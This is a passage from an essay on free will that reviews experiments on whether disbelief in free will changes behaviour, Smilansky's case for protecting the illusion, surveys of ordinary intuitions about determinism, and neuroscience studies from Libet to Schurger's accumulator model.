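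Those zeros are imprecise, because the correction can overshoot and reverse the direction of an effect, and the team recorded any such result as zero. The correction is also unreliable when there are few experiments, as there were for cheating, conformity and punishment. But a simpler comparison supports the same conclusion. Published experiments on antisocial behaviour had an average effect of 0.50, while unpublished ones averaged 0.15, which was not significantly different from zero.

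Experiments that had confirmed a change in belief did not find a larger effect on antisocial behaviour (0.30) than the rest (0.37), which counts against the idea that some experiments found nothing because they had failed to change anyone's belief. For cheating alone, the three experiments that had confirmed a change had an average effect of 0.94, and the other five averaged 0.02. But three of the four measurements behind the 0.94 came from Vohs and Schooler's own paper, so the difference is hardly independent support for that idea.

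The team also examined 49 experiments that reported a significant effect on any outcome, from gratitude to brain activity. When effects are real, very strong results should clearly outnumber borderline ones. Here the two were almost equally common. In all but one version of the analysis, the evidence of a real effect disappeared once the team left out the strongest result. The analysis also didn't show that there was no effect.

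### What a short text can test

A real effect on behaviour would be hard to detect in this way. Genschow's team cites research which found that attempts to change behaviour alter what people do about half as much as what they intend to do. If something similar holds for belief in free will, a shift of 0.29 in belief would change behaviour by about 0.15. An experiment would need about 700 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change that small. The experiments in the meta-analysis averaged about 90 per group, which gives them roughly a one in six chance. Pooling many experiments helps only if positive results are no more likely to be included than negative ones.

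The material also weakened belief in dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the body, at least as much as it weakened belief in free will, and it made people more fatalistic. Someone who reads Crick may conclude that her own deliberation makes no difference. This mistake is called bypassing, and a sceptic about free will such as Pereboom does not make it. So if she then cheated, that would not show that scepticism about free will makes people dishonest.

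Smilansky's claim is also about a whole society that has lost the belief, including children who never learn it. The participants in these experiments had grown up among people who praised and blamed them, and they returned to the same people afterwards. Even their change in belief may have been brief. The average shift was 0.38 when researchers measured belief right after the reading, and 0.21 when they measured it after another task.

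The experiments therefore don't refute him, although the early ones no longer support him. They count slightly against his worry about temptation, because someone who has just read that free will is an illusion has a ready excuse when she gets the chance to cheat. They provide very little evidence about whether people would lose their gratitude or self-respect over a lifetime. Following people who meet the arguments repeatedly over months or years would be more informative, although even they would still live among people who believe in free will.

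### Keeping people deceived

Suppose Ruth takes a philosophy course in prison and asks her tutor whether she could really have left the money alone. If the tutor agrees with Smilansky, he could tolerate the illusion by changing the subject, or maintain it by lying and telling her that she could. Smilansky sometimes asks only for toleration, but he also says that we ought to take care of our positive illusions. Anyone who did that for long would probably have to mislead people who ask direct questions.

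Misleading Ruth conflicts with Smilansky's own values. He criticises consequentialists for managing people instead of treating them as agents who can respond to reasons, but a tutor who hides the truth from Ruth because of its likely effects is managing her. She also loses more from the illusion than most people do. Others keep their sense of achievement, while she serves a sentence that may be partly unjust and can't protest against that injustice because nobody has told her about it.

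Many philosophers think a society should be able to state its moral principles openly. A policy of protecting a false belief fails this test, since announcing the policy would undermine it. Smilansky evidently isn't relying on secrecy, because he published both of his 2024 articles in free-to-read journals. He suggests that even philosophers should avoid fully internalising their conclusions. But he admits that people can't live with beliefs they fully realise are illusory, so his view has little to offer anyone it has convinced. *Choose Your Illusion* argues that a person who tried to regain the belief would discover on reflection that people do make free choices, in which case the belief was never an illusion.

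Deception could also cause distrust. If people learned that judges and scientists had been protecting a belief that the judges and scientists themselves thought false, they would have good reason to doubt whatever else they had been told by them. *Is Free Will a Necessary Fiction?* argues that systematic deception about our place in nature is not possible, necessary or desirable.

It is also unclear who should decide what the public may know. Most philosophers think people have free will, so illusionists would be shielding the public from a minority view that may be wrong, and discouraging the open debate that might show whether it is. Smilansky admits his policy is unfortunate and "somewhat demeaning", but insists that the risks of disbelief are too great. This defense requires good evidence of those risks, and experiments have so far provided very little.

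### Would people be kinder without it?

Bruce Waller, a sceptic, accuses Smilansky of helping to sustain a belief that supports a deeply unjust system of punishment. He thinks people who believe in just deserts grow comfortable with punishment because they come to see it as righteous instead of as a regrettable wrong. *Is Free Will a Necessary Fiction?* similarly argues that we would be morally better off without the belief.

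Shariff's experiments seemed to support such optimism, but the nine experiments on punishment together show at most a slight effect. In a 2020 study, Genschow and colleagues gave professional judges a text arguing against free will. It changed the judges' belief in free will but not their legal judgments. People who believe more strongly in free will tend to favour retributive punishment, but they also tend to be more religious and more conservative, so the belief may not be what makes them punitive. Neither optimistic sceptics nor Smilansky can therefore rely on these experiments.

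Smilansky agrees that much punishment is cruel, especially in the United States, but thinks we can reform it without giving up the belief in free will. Differences between countries give him some support. People in nearly every society hold one another responsible, yet some societies punish far more harshly than others, so belief in free will can't fully explain the cruelty. Waller can answer that the belief still makes reform harder. A voter who thinks Ruth deserves five years in prison won't be satisfied by evidence that one year would deter other bookkeepers just as well.

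## What ordinary people believe about free will

Voters who want Ruth to spend five years in prison may be relying on a false belief about what she could have done. Revisionists and eliminativists think the ordinary concept of free will contains a mistake of this kind. Vargas thinks people take free will to be an undetermined power to choose. Most compatibilists deny that people think of it this way. If they are right, Vargas's revision is unnecessary, and eliminativists can't say that people assume a power nobody has when they blame each other. Since 2005, experimental philosophers, who use surveys and experiments to study philosophical intuitions, have been trying to find out whether people do think of free will as Vargas says.

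In *A Defense of Natural Compatibilism*, Cova distinguishes the control people think responsibility requires from the control they think humans have. A voter might believe that Ruth's choice was undetermined and still be willing to blame her if it turned out to be determined. That voter's false belief would not undermine the blame, so retention would be the right response. Revisionists and eliminativists need the stronger claim that people think responsibility requires undetermined choice, which is the claim most of the research tests.

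No survey can show whether compatibilism is true. Nahmias and his colleagues say only that if a theory of freedom conflicts with common intuitions, it should explain why people have those intuitions and why they are mistaken.

### A supercomputer and two universes

Nahmias and three colleagues published the first studies in 2005 and 2006. Their participants were undergraduates who had never studied free will. In one story, a supercomputer knows all the laws of nature and the current state of everything in the world. Twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, it deduces that he will rob a bank at an exact date and time, and he does. 83 per cent of participants said Jeremy was blameworthy. Of those asked about free will, 76 per cent said he acted of his own free will. In a version where he saves a child from a burning building, 88 per cent thought he deserved praise and 68 per cent thought he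 acted freely. In another, where he goes jogging, 79 per cent said he did so of his own free will.

Most participants thought such a computer was impossible, so the researchers asked them to imagine it anyway. Another difficulty is that predicting an action is different from determining it, so the researchers wrote a second story about identical twins whose genes and upbringing completely cause their values. Fred grows up with the selfish Jerksons and Barney with the kindly Kindersons. Sixty per cent of participants blamed Fred for doing wrong and 64 per cent praised Barney for doing right, smaller majorities than in the first story.

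Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe got a very different answer in 2007 by asking a more general question. They described Universe A, in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including human decisions, and Universe B, in which human decisions are the one exception. About 90 per cent of participants thought our universe was more like B. When asked whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible for their actions, 86 per cent of one group said no. Another group read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary. In this group, 72 per cent said Bill was fully responsible.

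Nichols and Knobe suggested that people's answers to the general question reflect what they really think, and that Bill's crime makes them too angry to apply that view. In a further experiment, 64 per cent said that a rapist in Universe A could be fully responsible, but only 23 per cent said the same of a man who cheated on his taxes. In Universe B, the figures were 95 and 89 per cent.

Other researchers had trouble repeating this result. In 2014 Adam Feltz and Cova combined 30 published and unpublished studies and found that emotion had only a small effect, although the difference between abstract and concrete questions was robust. Cova and other colleagues had tested patients with a form of dementia that blunts emotional reactions. If anger produced the compatibilist answers, these patients should have given fewer of them, but they blamed people in deterministic stories about as often as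 healthy participants did.

The difference between abstract and concrete questions also appears outside the United States. *Do we have (in)compatibilist intuitions?* (Inarimori, Honma and Miyazono, 2024) reviews two large comparisons. In 2010 Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues asked the abstract question, and 75 per cent of people in the United States, 72 in India, 68 in Colombia and 63 in Hong Kong said that nobody in Universe A could be fully responsible. In 2019 Hannikainen and colleagues used a concrete story much like Bill's in 20 countries, and people were generally willing to blame and punish. Together, the studies suggest that something about the two kinds of question produces different answers in many cultures. Either study alone could have given the impression that people everywhere hold one view, incompatibilism in the first case and compatibilism in the second.

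### Mistaking determinism for bypassing

Dylan Murray and Nahmias think that most people who seem to be incompatibilists have misunderstood determinism. On their view, these people take "completely caused by what happened before" to mean that a person's beliefs and desires make no difference. Anyone who made this mistake, called bypassing, would have good reason to deny responsibility, since compatibilists also excuse people whose minds play no part in what they do.

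Nahmias's earlier survey about a distant planet supports this explanation. In the version about thoughts, desires and plans, 77 per cent of participants said the inhabitants deserved credit or blame, compared with only 19 per cent in the version about neural processes. The explanation also fits Bill's case, because the story mentions his motive, which makes it hard to suppose that his desires had no effect.

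To measure bypassing, Murray and Nahmias asked participants how much they agreed that in Universe A people's decisions, wants and beliefs have no effect on what they "end up being caused to do", and that people have no control over what they do. They averaged each participant's answers to get a bypassing score. Differences in these scores statistically accounted for the whole effect of the different stories on judgements of free will and responsibility.

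The last of the four statements is a poor test, because an incompatibilist who understands determinism might still agree that people in Universe A lack control. In 2013, David Rose and Nichols raised the related worry that participants might first decide that nobody in Universe A is free, and agree with the bypassing statements for that reason. In their statistical comparison, this order fitted the data better than the reverse.

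Cova responds with a simulation of 200 participants, programmed so that bypassing causes their judgements about free will. Once he added enough random error to the bypassing scores, the same kind of software selected the reverse order. The better fit therefore doesn't establish which order is correct, though the simulation can't show that Rose and Nichols are wrong.

Gunnar Björnsson tested the bypassing statements by adding a statement with roughly the opposite meaning, that earlier events cause actions by affecting what a person believes and wants. People who agreed with the bypassing statements should have rejected the new one, but people had a weak tendency to agree with both.

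Cova suspected that people were interpreting "what he wants" as "what he *really* wants". He gave 499 people a story in which John, a neuroscientist, gets his aunt's neighbour Bill to kill her. John takes control of Bill's body in one version, gives him an irresistible urge to kill in another, and offers him money in a third. Participants rated statements from −3 to 3. As expected, they agreed with the bypassing statements when John controlled Bill's body (averages of 1.9 and 2.4, depending on whether Bill had his own reasons to kill her) and disagreed when John paid him (−1.4 and −1.3). But they also agreed when Bill acted on the implanted urge (1.1 and 1.9), even though the urge was one of his mental states. Björnsson's statement did worse, since people tended to agree with it slightly even when John controlled Bill's body.

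This explains how people can accept both statements without contradicting themselves, but it weakens Murray and Nahmias's argument. Someone who says that wants have no effect in Universe A may understand that desires cause actions there, but mean that desires with outside causes aren't truly the person's own. Pereboom says something similar about the manipulated Professor Plum. This view may be mistaken, but it is a reason for being an incompatibilist, not a failure to understand determinism.

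### Smuggling chance into the story

In 2020, Nadelhoffer, Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols made the opposite accusation, that many people who seem to be compatibilists never accept that the story is deterministic. These people blame Jeremy because they still assume he could do something other than what the computer predicts. Philosophers call this error intrusion, because people's ordinary view of human choice intrudes on the story they are supposed to imagine.

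For its best measure, the team asked participants how likely it was, from 0 to 100, that Jeremy would do something different from what the computer predicted. Any answer but 0 contradicts the story, yet only 47 per cent of participants answered 0 in concrete cases with a human agent, and 32 per cent did in abstract ones. Some of the others may merely have doubted that any computer is perfect, since even an answer of 1 counted as an error.

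Cova reanalysed the data, separating people who answered 0 from everyone else. The table shows the share whose answers were above the midpoint of the scale.

| Judgement | Answered 0 | Answered more than 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete case: acted of his own free will | 48% | 78% |
| Concrete case: fully morally responsible | 62% | 79% |
| Abstract case: people act of their own free will | 21% | 78% |
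| Abstract case: people are fully morally responsible | 41% | 82% |

People who accepted that the outcome was certain were less willing to attribute free will or responsibility, as the intrusion theory predicts. But most of them still held the person responsible in the concrete cases. They gave much more negative answers to the abstract questions than to the concrete ones, so intrusion can't explain the difference.

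Other researchers tried to make sure participants noticed determinism. Nadelhoffer, Yin and Graves, in *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise*, described Jim, who decides to walk his dog. In the deterministic version, he could have chosen differently only if earlier events had been different. In the other version, he could have chosen differently even if earlier events had all been the same. They analysed the answers of 257 people, who rated Jim's free will at about 3 out of 7 in the deterministic version and 6.2 in the other, and his moral responsibility at 3.7 and 6.1. Walking a dog rarely makes anyone angry, so people seem to give incompatibilist answers about particular actions too, once they notice what determinism rules out.

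But the deterministic story also says that the universe is "like a train moving down the tracks", that everything in Jim's life is "in the cards" and that he is not the only deciding factor in what he does. These phrases could easily encourage bypassing, which the researchers didn't test for. One of the four statements they used to measure free will was that Jim's choices make a difference to what he does, so anyone who thought determinism made his choices useless would have given him a low score for free will. This doesn't affect the responsibility scores directly, although people who make that mistake will tend to deny responsibility as well.

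An older survey avoided such stories by asking people what they mean when they think "I could have chosen otherwise" after a hard decision. Sixty-two per cent said they meant that they could have done so only if something had been different, such as their thoughts or desires, and 35 per cent that they could have even if everything had been the same. In *The Free-Will Intuitions Scale and the question of natural compatibilism*, Deery, Davis and Carey had people rate their agreement with statements instead of choosing between answers about a story. Participants tended to accept both kinds of statement, though they agreed more with the conditional ones (5.06 on average) than with the unconditional ones (4.27, barely above the midpoint). Deery and his co-authors took this as evidence that people are both compatibilists and incompatibilists. Nadelhoffer and colleagues object that participants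 were describing the undetermined world they think they live in, so their answers don't show what they would say about a deterministic one.

### Knobe and Murray: a strange belief or no belief?

If both kinds of error are common, very few people may have understood the stories. Cova and Martinez (2024), in *Failure to Comprehend Determinism or Failure to Measure Comprehension?*, describe a 2023 experiment by Nadelhoffer and others in which 57 per cent of participants failed a test for intrusion, 91 per cent failed one for bypassing, and 90 per cent failed a test of whether they could tell determinism from fatalism. When Samuel Murray (not Dylan Murray) and his colleagues compared seven stories from earlier studies, fewer than 3 per cent of participants made no mistakes.

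Most researchers respond by trying to write clearer stories. Knobe (2025), in *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, argues that they should take the answers at face value. He thinks people mean it when they say that actions in a deterministic universe don't depend on beliefs and values. He compares this to a survey on abortion where some participants say that the fetus's soul goes straight to hell. Researchers may think this is false, but they shouldn't rewrite the questions until people stop saying it, because the survey is meant to find out what people believe.

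Knobe's best evidence is a contrast with computers. When researchers ask whether a computer's output would depend on its data and code in a deterministic universe, people say yes. Since people apply determinism correctly to a machine, they don't misunderstand it in general, and Knobe concludes that they think human action works in a radically different way. People also say that in a deterministic universe someone could crave ice cream and give in, but couldn't crave it and resist. Knobe takes this to mean that people think determinism would destroy ordinary self-control as well as moral responsibility.

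Murray replied in the comments that people's answers are too inconsistent to express any view. In one of his studies, a fair number of participants agreed with all of the following statements about a person's action.

- It makes no sense to say that he made his own choice.
- He will do it no matter what.
- There was at least a slight chance that he could have chosen not to, even if everything before his decision had been exactly the same.

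The third statement contradicts the second. Murray concludes that people who haven't taken a philosophy class have no concept of determinism, and so no view about whether free will is compatible with it. In his version of Knobe's analogy, someone says that abortion violates the fetus's right to life but doesn't kill anything. This person might have a very sophisticated theory, but more probably doesn't know what they are talking about.

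Knobe agreed that the answers conflict. He thinks people have both compatibilist and incompatibilist intuitions, as philosophers do. Unlike most people, philosophers feel puzzled by the conflict and may spend decades on it. He thinks such conflicts are part of what makes something a philosophical problem, and he expects to find them in other problems, such as the Ship of Theseus. Murray accepted that people can give inconsistent answers about something even when they have a concept of it, so inconsistency alone doesn't prove Murray's view.

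People treat computers and human beings differently, which seems to count against Murray, because they would have no reason to do so if they understood nothing about determinism. But this supports Knobe only in part, since people may be right about the computer just because they already know that computers run on code, without having thought about determinism.

The disagreement matters for revisionism. If Knobe is right, Vargas has correctly described half of what people think, and revising the concept could mean keeping the other half. If Murray is right, common sense includes no view on whether free will requires indeterminism. People could still have a concept of free will, just as they had a concept of fire before anyone had heard of oxygen. But revisionists couldn't say that this concept contains an incompatibilist mistake, and compatibilists couldn't say that ordinary people agree with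 them.

### Answers that serve a wish to blame

People's answers might also conflict because they depend on what people want to be true. Clark, Winegard and Baumeister (2019), in *Forget the Folk*, argue that most people have no stable view about determinism but badly want to go on holding one another responsible, so they say whatever allows this. Clark and her co-authors compare surveys about free will to asking people whether soul mates need immaterial souls, since the answers might come from Hollywood films or wishful thinking rather than a theory of the soul.

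In their first study, 106 students read that humans have free will and can deserve praise and blame. Half then read an argument that the universe is deterministic, and the other half read an argument that it isn't. The researchers then asked all of them whether free will and responsibility are possible if prior causes make all human behaviour inevitable. Of those who had read the case for determinism, 44 per cent said yes and 26 per cent said no. Of the others, 21 per cent said yes and 54 per cent said no. The researchers propose that determinism threatened the first group's belief in responsibility, and that these students protected the belief by becoming compatibilists.

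The argument for determinism could have had this effect for a simpler reason. Students who read it were told that different past events would have given people different thoughts and desires, which would have led to different decisions. This clearly explains why determinism doesn't involve bypassing, and the students who read the other argument got no such explanation. Also, only 41 per cent of the students who read the argument for determinism understood that determinism makes decisions certain.

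The second study, with 370 students, didn't support the theory in the way the researchers predicted. They expected that mentioning a murderer or a generous donor would make people more willing to hold others responsible mainly when human behaviour was inevitable, because only then was responsibility in danger. But the effect was about the same when behaviour was not inevitable. A later study in the series fits the theory better. Participants became less compatibilist after reading that moral responsibility could survive without free will, as we would expect if they had defended free will only to preserve responsibility.

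In *Folk Intuitions about Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, Inarimori, Haruki and Miyazono, researchers in Japan, compared this motive with the two kinds of misunderstanding. They asked 999 adults about Takashi, who lives in a deterministic universe and poisons his wife's tea so that he can be with another woman. Participants rated his free will and blameworthiness. They also rated eight statements testing for bypassing and intrusion, and two about their own wishes, "I want Takashi to be morally blamed" and "I want Takashi to be punished".

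All the factors together accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in how blameworthy people thought Takashi was. Leaving out the two statements about wishes reduced this to 14 per cent, while leaving out bypassing reduced it only to 45. This is weaker support for Clark than it seems, because wanting someone to be blamed is very close to thinking that he is blameworthy. People who had calmly decided that Takashi was to blame would presumably also want others to blame him. The researchers also point out that they measured only a correlation. For judgements about free will, where the wording overlaps less with the statements about wishes, bypassing mattered slightly more than the wish to punish.

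The Japanese results also count against the intrusion theory. Most participants rejected the intrusion statements, and those who accepted them were hardly more likely to give compatibilist answers once the researchers controlled for the other factors. Bypassing was much more common. People who showed it blamed Takashi less, but their average rating was still 5.3 out of 7, compared with 6.2 for the rest. That much blame is awkward for compatibilists too, because they would not blame someone whose beliefs and desires had no effect on what he did.

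Clark's explanation, that people believe in free will because they want to uphold responsibility, is less secure than it was. Lam and Yeung (2025), in *Folk Conceptions of Free Will*, report that attempts to replicate the finding have had inconsistent results. Not every influence on people's answers has to be a bias, either. Adina Roskies and Nichols found that people are much more willing to say that someone can be responsible in a deterministic universe if that universe is our own than if it is imaginary. Clark's team sees this as a sign that people are protecting their ability to blame fellow humans, but it would also make sense if what free will requires depends on what our own universe is like. Andrew Latham's book *Indirect Freedom*, according to The Experimental Philosophy Blog, defends the related idea that the ordinary concept of free will is conditional.

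Lam and Yeung's systematic review covers 36 studies with 10,176 participants and isn't limited to stories about determinism. It found that people, especially educated Americans, think of free will as the ability to choose in line with one's goals and desires, without coercion and reasonably free from constraints. The evidence about determinism was inconclusive. Ruth had free will in the sense the review describes, and she could have had it in a deterministic world. This slightly favours compatibilists, though a libertarian can say that people take for granted that such choices are undetermined.

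### Telling a mixed concept from no concept

The review by Inarimori and colleagues leaves open whether most people have one kind of intuition about determinism, both kinds, or neither. Knobe argues that most people have both, and Murray argues that they have neither. Most existing studies can't distinguish these two views because researchers don't know whether conflicting answers come from conflicting intuitions or from confusing questions.

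Some of the confusion comes from the questions. In the 2023 experiment, 90 per cent of those tested for fatalism seemed to think an action had to happen no matter what, while 57 per cent of those tested for intrusion seemed to think it might not have happened. If the groups were alike, at least 47 per cent of people would accept both of these contradictory claims. Cova and Martinez think it more likely that participants misunderstood at least one set of questions. "He could have done otherwise" is true in a deterministic world if it means that he would have done otherwise had the past been different. When other researchers specified that the past stays the same, far fewer people seemed to make the intrusion error. Cova and Martinez also suspect that some online participants weren't paying attention. In their own studies, intrusion was much less common than earlier researchers had claimed,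 and a better description of determinism reduced the other errors.

Time loops are one promising way to describe determinism, and *One more time* presents them as a way to study how people think about responsibility and human agency. In a study that Cova describes, 4,430 volunteers imagined living through the same period again and again. Of these, 72.5 per cent said that the people around them would always act the same way unless they intervened. Within that group, 91 per cent held a man who repeatedly killed his neighbour morally responsible. The volunteers could easily talk him out of it, so his reasons were clearly not being bypassed. However, a loop doesn't guarantee that people are imagining determinism, because they might expect the man to do the same thing every time without thinking that he has to.

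Researchers could instead ask people what it is like to make a decision. But Honma, Inarimori and Miyazono (2025) warn in *Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?* that this experience may vary between people, be shaped by what they already believe, and be hard to report reliably. For example, someone who believes that choices are undetermined may think they can feel this when they decide.

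A better test would follow the same people over time. Researchers could first explain complete causation, using lightning and computers as examples, and keep only participants who could apply the idea to a new example. They would then ask each person an abstract question and a concrete one. The questions would cover harmless acts as well as crimes, so that a wish to punish couldn't explain the results. Each question would come in several wordings with the same meaning, and participants would answer them all again a month later.

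If people have a mixed concept, each person should give the same conflicting answers however the questions are worded and on both occasions, and should feel somewhat drawn to each answer when they see the two side by side. If they have no concept of determinism, their answers should change with the wording and from one month to the next, and they should give up either answer easily.

This test needs a standard for how much change is too much. Murray's examples could supply one, since he thinks ordinary people clearly have a concept of happiness but may have no concept of nuclear fission. Researchers could ask equally difficult questions about both and see which set of answers is more like the answers about determinism. They would also need a group that had no lesson on causation. If stable conflicts appeared only among people who had taken the lesson, Murray could argue that it had given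 them the concept, as a first philosophy class might.

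## What neuroscience shows about choice

Surveys can show what people believe about their choices but not whether the beliefs are true. Some neuroscientists say that experiments on the brain have already shown them to be false. That conclusion usually runs together three claims:

- Choices have physical causes.
- Conscious intentions do not cause actions.
- Choices are determined.

Most parties to the debate can accept that choices have physical causes. If physical causes fully accounted for choices, that would be a problem for Dupré, for anyone who thinks that an immaterial soul chooses, and probably for agent-causal libertarians. If choices are determined, only libertarians have to revise their view.

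The claim that conscious intentions don't cause actions would, if true, be the most damaging to theories of responsibility. Ruth spent three weeks consciously planning the theft. If none of that planning helped cause it, compatibilists would find it hard to say that she controlled her actions by weighing reasons, and Kane could hardly credit her with an effort of will. Even Pereboom, who thinks that asking people for their reasons can help them become better people, would have to explain how it does so.

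### Libet's clock

In 1965 Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered that a slow change in electrical potential at the scalp precedes self-paced movements. This readiness potential can begin a second or more before the movement. Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, asked whether people are aware of intending to move that early.

The results come from five students, who watched a spot of light circle a clock face once every 2.56 seconds. After the first circuit, the students flexed their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it. They then reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the forearm recorded when the muscle became active.

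In runs of 40 movements that the students described as entirely spontaneous, the readiness potential began on average 535 milliseconds before the muscle became active. The reported wish to move came only 192 milliseconds before. The brain activity therefore began about a third of a second before the reported wish, and Libet concluded that the brain begins a voluntary act unconsciously.

Libet (1999) argues in *Do We Have Free Will?* that people can still exercise free will by vetoing an act in the fifth of a second between becoming aware of the intention and moving. But a veto is itself a decision, so unless it differs from other decisions, unconscious brain activity should lead up to it too.

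The clock gave only rough timings. On average, the students dated faint pulses on the hand about 47 milliseconds too early, and they dated their own movements 86 milliseconds before the muscle became active. These errors are too small to explain a gap of a third of a second, but people may date an urge less accurately than a touch. A more serious limitation is that the readiness potential is too faint to measure reliably in a single movement. Libet's team could see it only by averaging 40 movements, so they couldn't tell what had happened in the brain before any one movement.

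### Predicting a choice from the brain

Libet's students chose when to move, but not which movement to make. *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon et al., 2008) added a choice between two buttons. People lay in a brain scanner watching a letter that changed every half second. When they felt the urge, they pressed a button with either the left or the right index finger, then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. By their reports, they usually decided within a second of the press.

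The researchers trained a computer program to recognise patterns of brain activity that preceded left and right button presses in 12 people. Patterns near the front of the brain carried information about the choice seven seconds before the conscious decision. The scanner measures blood flow, which lags behind neural activity, so the researchers estimated that the information was present up to ten seconds before the decision.

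The program's early predictions were right no more than about 60 times in 100, compared with 50 for guessing. Scanners are crude, so a better instrument might predict more accurately. But a slight leaning towards one button would also produce this result, even if the person had not yet decided. John-Dylan Haynes, one of the team, said in a press release from Informationsdienst Wissenschaft that they didn't yet know where the brain makes the final decision, or whether a person could still reverse what these areas had prepared.

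Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011), in *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex*, measured brain activity much more precisely. Their 12 participants had epilepsy, and surgeons had already put electrodes in their brains to find where the seizures began. While the patients did a version of Libet's task, the team recorded the activity of 1,019 neurons or small clusters of neurons. Of the 760 in the medial frontal lobe, 128 changed their firing rate in the last 400 milliseconds before the reported decision, some speeding up and others slowing down.

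A program could detect the coming decision with over 80 per cent accuracy 700 milliseconds before the patients reported it, using 256 neurons pooled across patients from an area involved in preparing movements. This accuracy is much higher than 60 per cent, but the task was easier. The program only had to distinguish activity shortly before a decision from activity a second or two earlier, and every recording ended in a movement. It did not have to monitor brain activity continuously and predict whether a movement was coming at all. Fried and colleagues leave open whether the neural changes cause the experience of deciding.

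None of these results shows that someone else made the choice. Practical Ethics' *Who's this 'we', Dr Soon?* (2008) points out that whether the scanner study threatens free will depends on what "we" means: our conscious selves, our whole minds, or the whole system of body, brain and mind. If the activity at the front of Ruth's brain is part of how she decides, she has started to decide before she notices.

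### A rise that nobody decided on

That reply still assumes that the early activity is the beginning of a decision. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012) proposed instead, in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, that the slow rise is largely a product of how researchers average their data.

Someone who takes part in Libet's experiment has agreed to move at some point in the next several seconds. On Schurger's model, this agreement raises activity in the motor system to a level not far below the threshold for moving. The activity then wanders up and down at random until a fluctuation carries it over the threshold, and the person moves. If x is the level of activity, its change over a short time Δt is

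Δx = (I − kx)Δt + noise

where I is a steady push towards moving and k is the rate at which activity leaks away. Schurger's team set I at 0.11 and k at 0.5, so push and leak balance when x is 0.11 ÷ 0.5, or 0.22. With the noise they added, x typically strays about 0.1 to either side of that level. The threshold was 0.298, so quite an ordinary fluctuation can cross it, but nothing in the model settles in advance when one will.

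The fluctuations take a second or two to die away, so activity that has just reached the threshold was probably fairly high a moment earlier. In the invented figures below, a researcher lines up four movements at the moment activity crosses the threshold of 10, then averages the activity backwards from that point.

| | 2 s before | 1.5 s before | 1 s before | 0.5 s before | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
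| Movement 1 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Movement 2 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Movement 3 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| Movement 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| Average | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 10 |

Activity falls at some point in each of the four cases, but the average in the bottom row never falls. Someone who saw only the average might say that the brain began preparing to move a second and a half beforehand, although this didn't happen in any of the four cases. At other times activity will have climbed to 7 or 8 and sunk back without a movement. The table omits those episodes because the researcher averages backwards only from movements that occurred.

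On this account, the decision to move now is the threshold crossing, which the team placed about 150 milliseconds before the button press. Their participants reported an urge to move 152 milliseconds before the press on average. If the model is right, awareness doesn't lag a third of a second behind the decision, because the decision hadn't yet been made for most of that time.

Schurger's team first chose the model's settings to match how long 14 people waited before moving. The same settings then reproduced the shape of those people's readiness potentials almost exactly. In a second experiment, unpredictable clicks interrupted 13 people, who had to press the button as fast as they could when they heard one. The model predicts that people will respond fastest when a fluctuation happens to have brought them close to the threshold. The fastest third of responses did follow a larger build-up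 than the slowest third. The build-up began before the click, which people could not predict, so it was not preparation for responding to the click.

Schurger and colleagues say that this shows only that the readiness potential could reflect such fluctuations. Later work has extended and complicated the model. In *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, Schurger (2018) replaced the model's simpler noise with noise that is correlated over time, as it is in real brains. He found that the revised model predicts how the shape of the potential relates to reported decision times and to how long people wait.

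In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (2018), Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues studied people waiting for a target on a screen. In some blocks people could choose to skip ahead, and in others the experimenters told them when to skip. Brain activity varied less and less from trial to trial as a skip approached, and this convergence was stronger when people chose the moment themselves. The basic model doesn't predict this pattern and could reproduce it only by assuming that noise decreases before a self-initiated act. The finding suggests that the brain prepares in a consistent way, which supports part of the older interpretation, although preparing to act isn't the same as having decided.

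A more recent study, *Probing for intentions*, concludes that the early part of the readiness potential does not reflect awareness of preparing to move. This removes one defense of the older view, that people are dimly aware of a decision under way and only report it late. The finding does not show whether the early part reflects random fluctuation or unconscious preparation, since people would be unaware of both.

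The model also applies less easily to the brain scans. *Slow Accumulations of Neural Activities in Multiple Cortical Regions Precede Self-Initiation* reports that activity builds up in sensory, association and motor areas for several seconds before people move, and proposes that accumulation across such networks starts the movement. But in Soon's study, activity in the area at the front of the brain that best predicted left or right differed in pattern between the two choices and did not rise overall. It is still reasonable to guess that random fluctuations tipped people towards one button, as they might tip someone equally hungry and thirsty towards the coffee or the muffin, and such a bias need not count as a hidden decision.

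### Choices that matter

Adina Roskies, among others, has objected that arbitrary movements are poor models of free action. Hardly anyone cares exactly when they flex a wrist, whereas Ruth's choice mattered to her and to many other people, and she had reasons on both sides.

In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) compared deliberate and arbitrary choices. Participants repeatedly chose between two charities. In some blocks, their choice could send $1,000 to the charity they preferred and nothing to the other. In the remaining blocks, both charities would get $500 whichever key the participant pressed, so the choice was arbitrary. The usual readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but was absent before the deliberate ones.

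This fits Schurger's model well, because noise should settle a choice only when reasons don't. It also means that we may learn very little from Libet's result about decisions like Ruth's. But it doesn't show that conscious thought produced the deliberate choices. Some other kind of brain activity must have preceded them, and we can't tell from the absence of one signal whether that activity was conscious.

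### Wegner and the feeling of doing something

The psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues studied the experience of willing an action. In one experiment, described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, someone else moved participants' hands to point at an icon. Participants felt more responsible for the movement if they heard the icon's name just before it. Wegner concluded that we infer that we willed an action when a matching thought came first, and that the experience of willing does not help cause the action.

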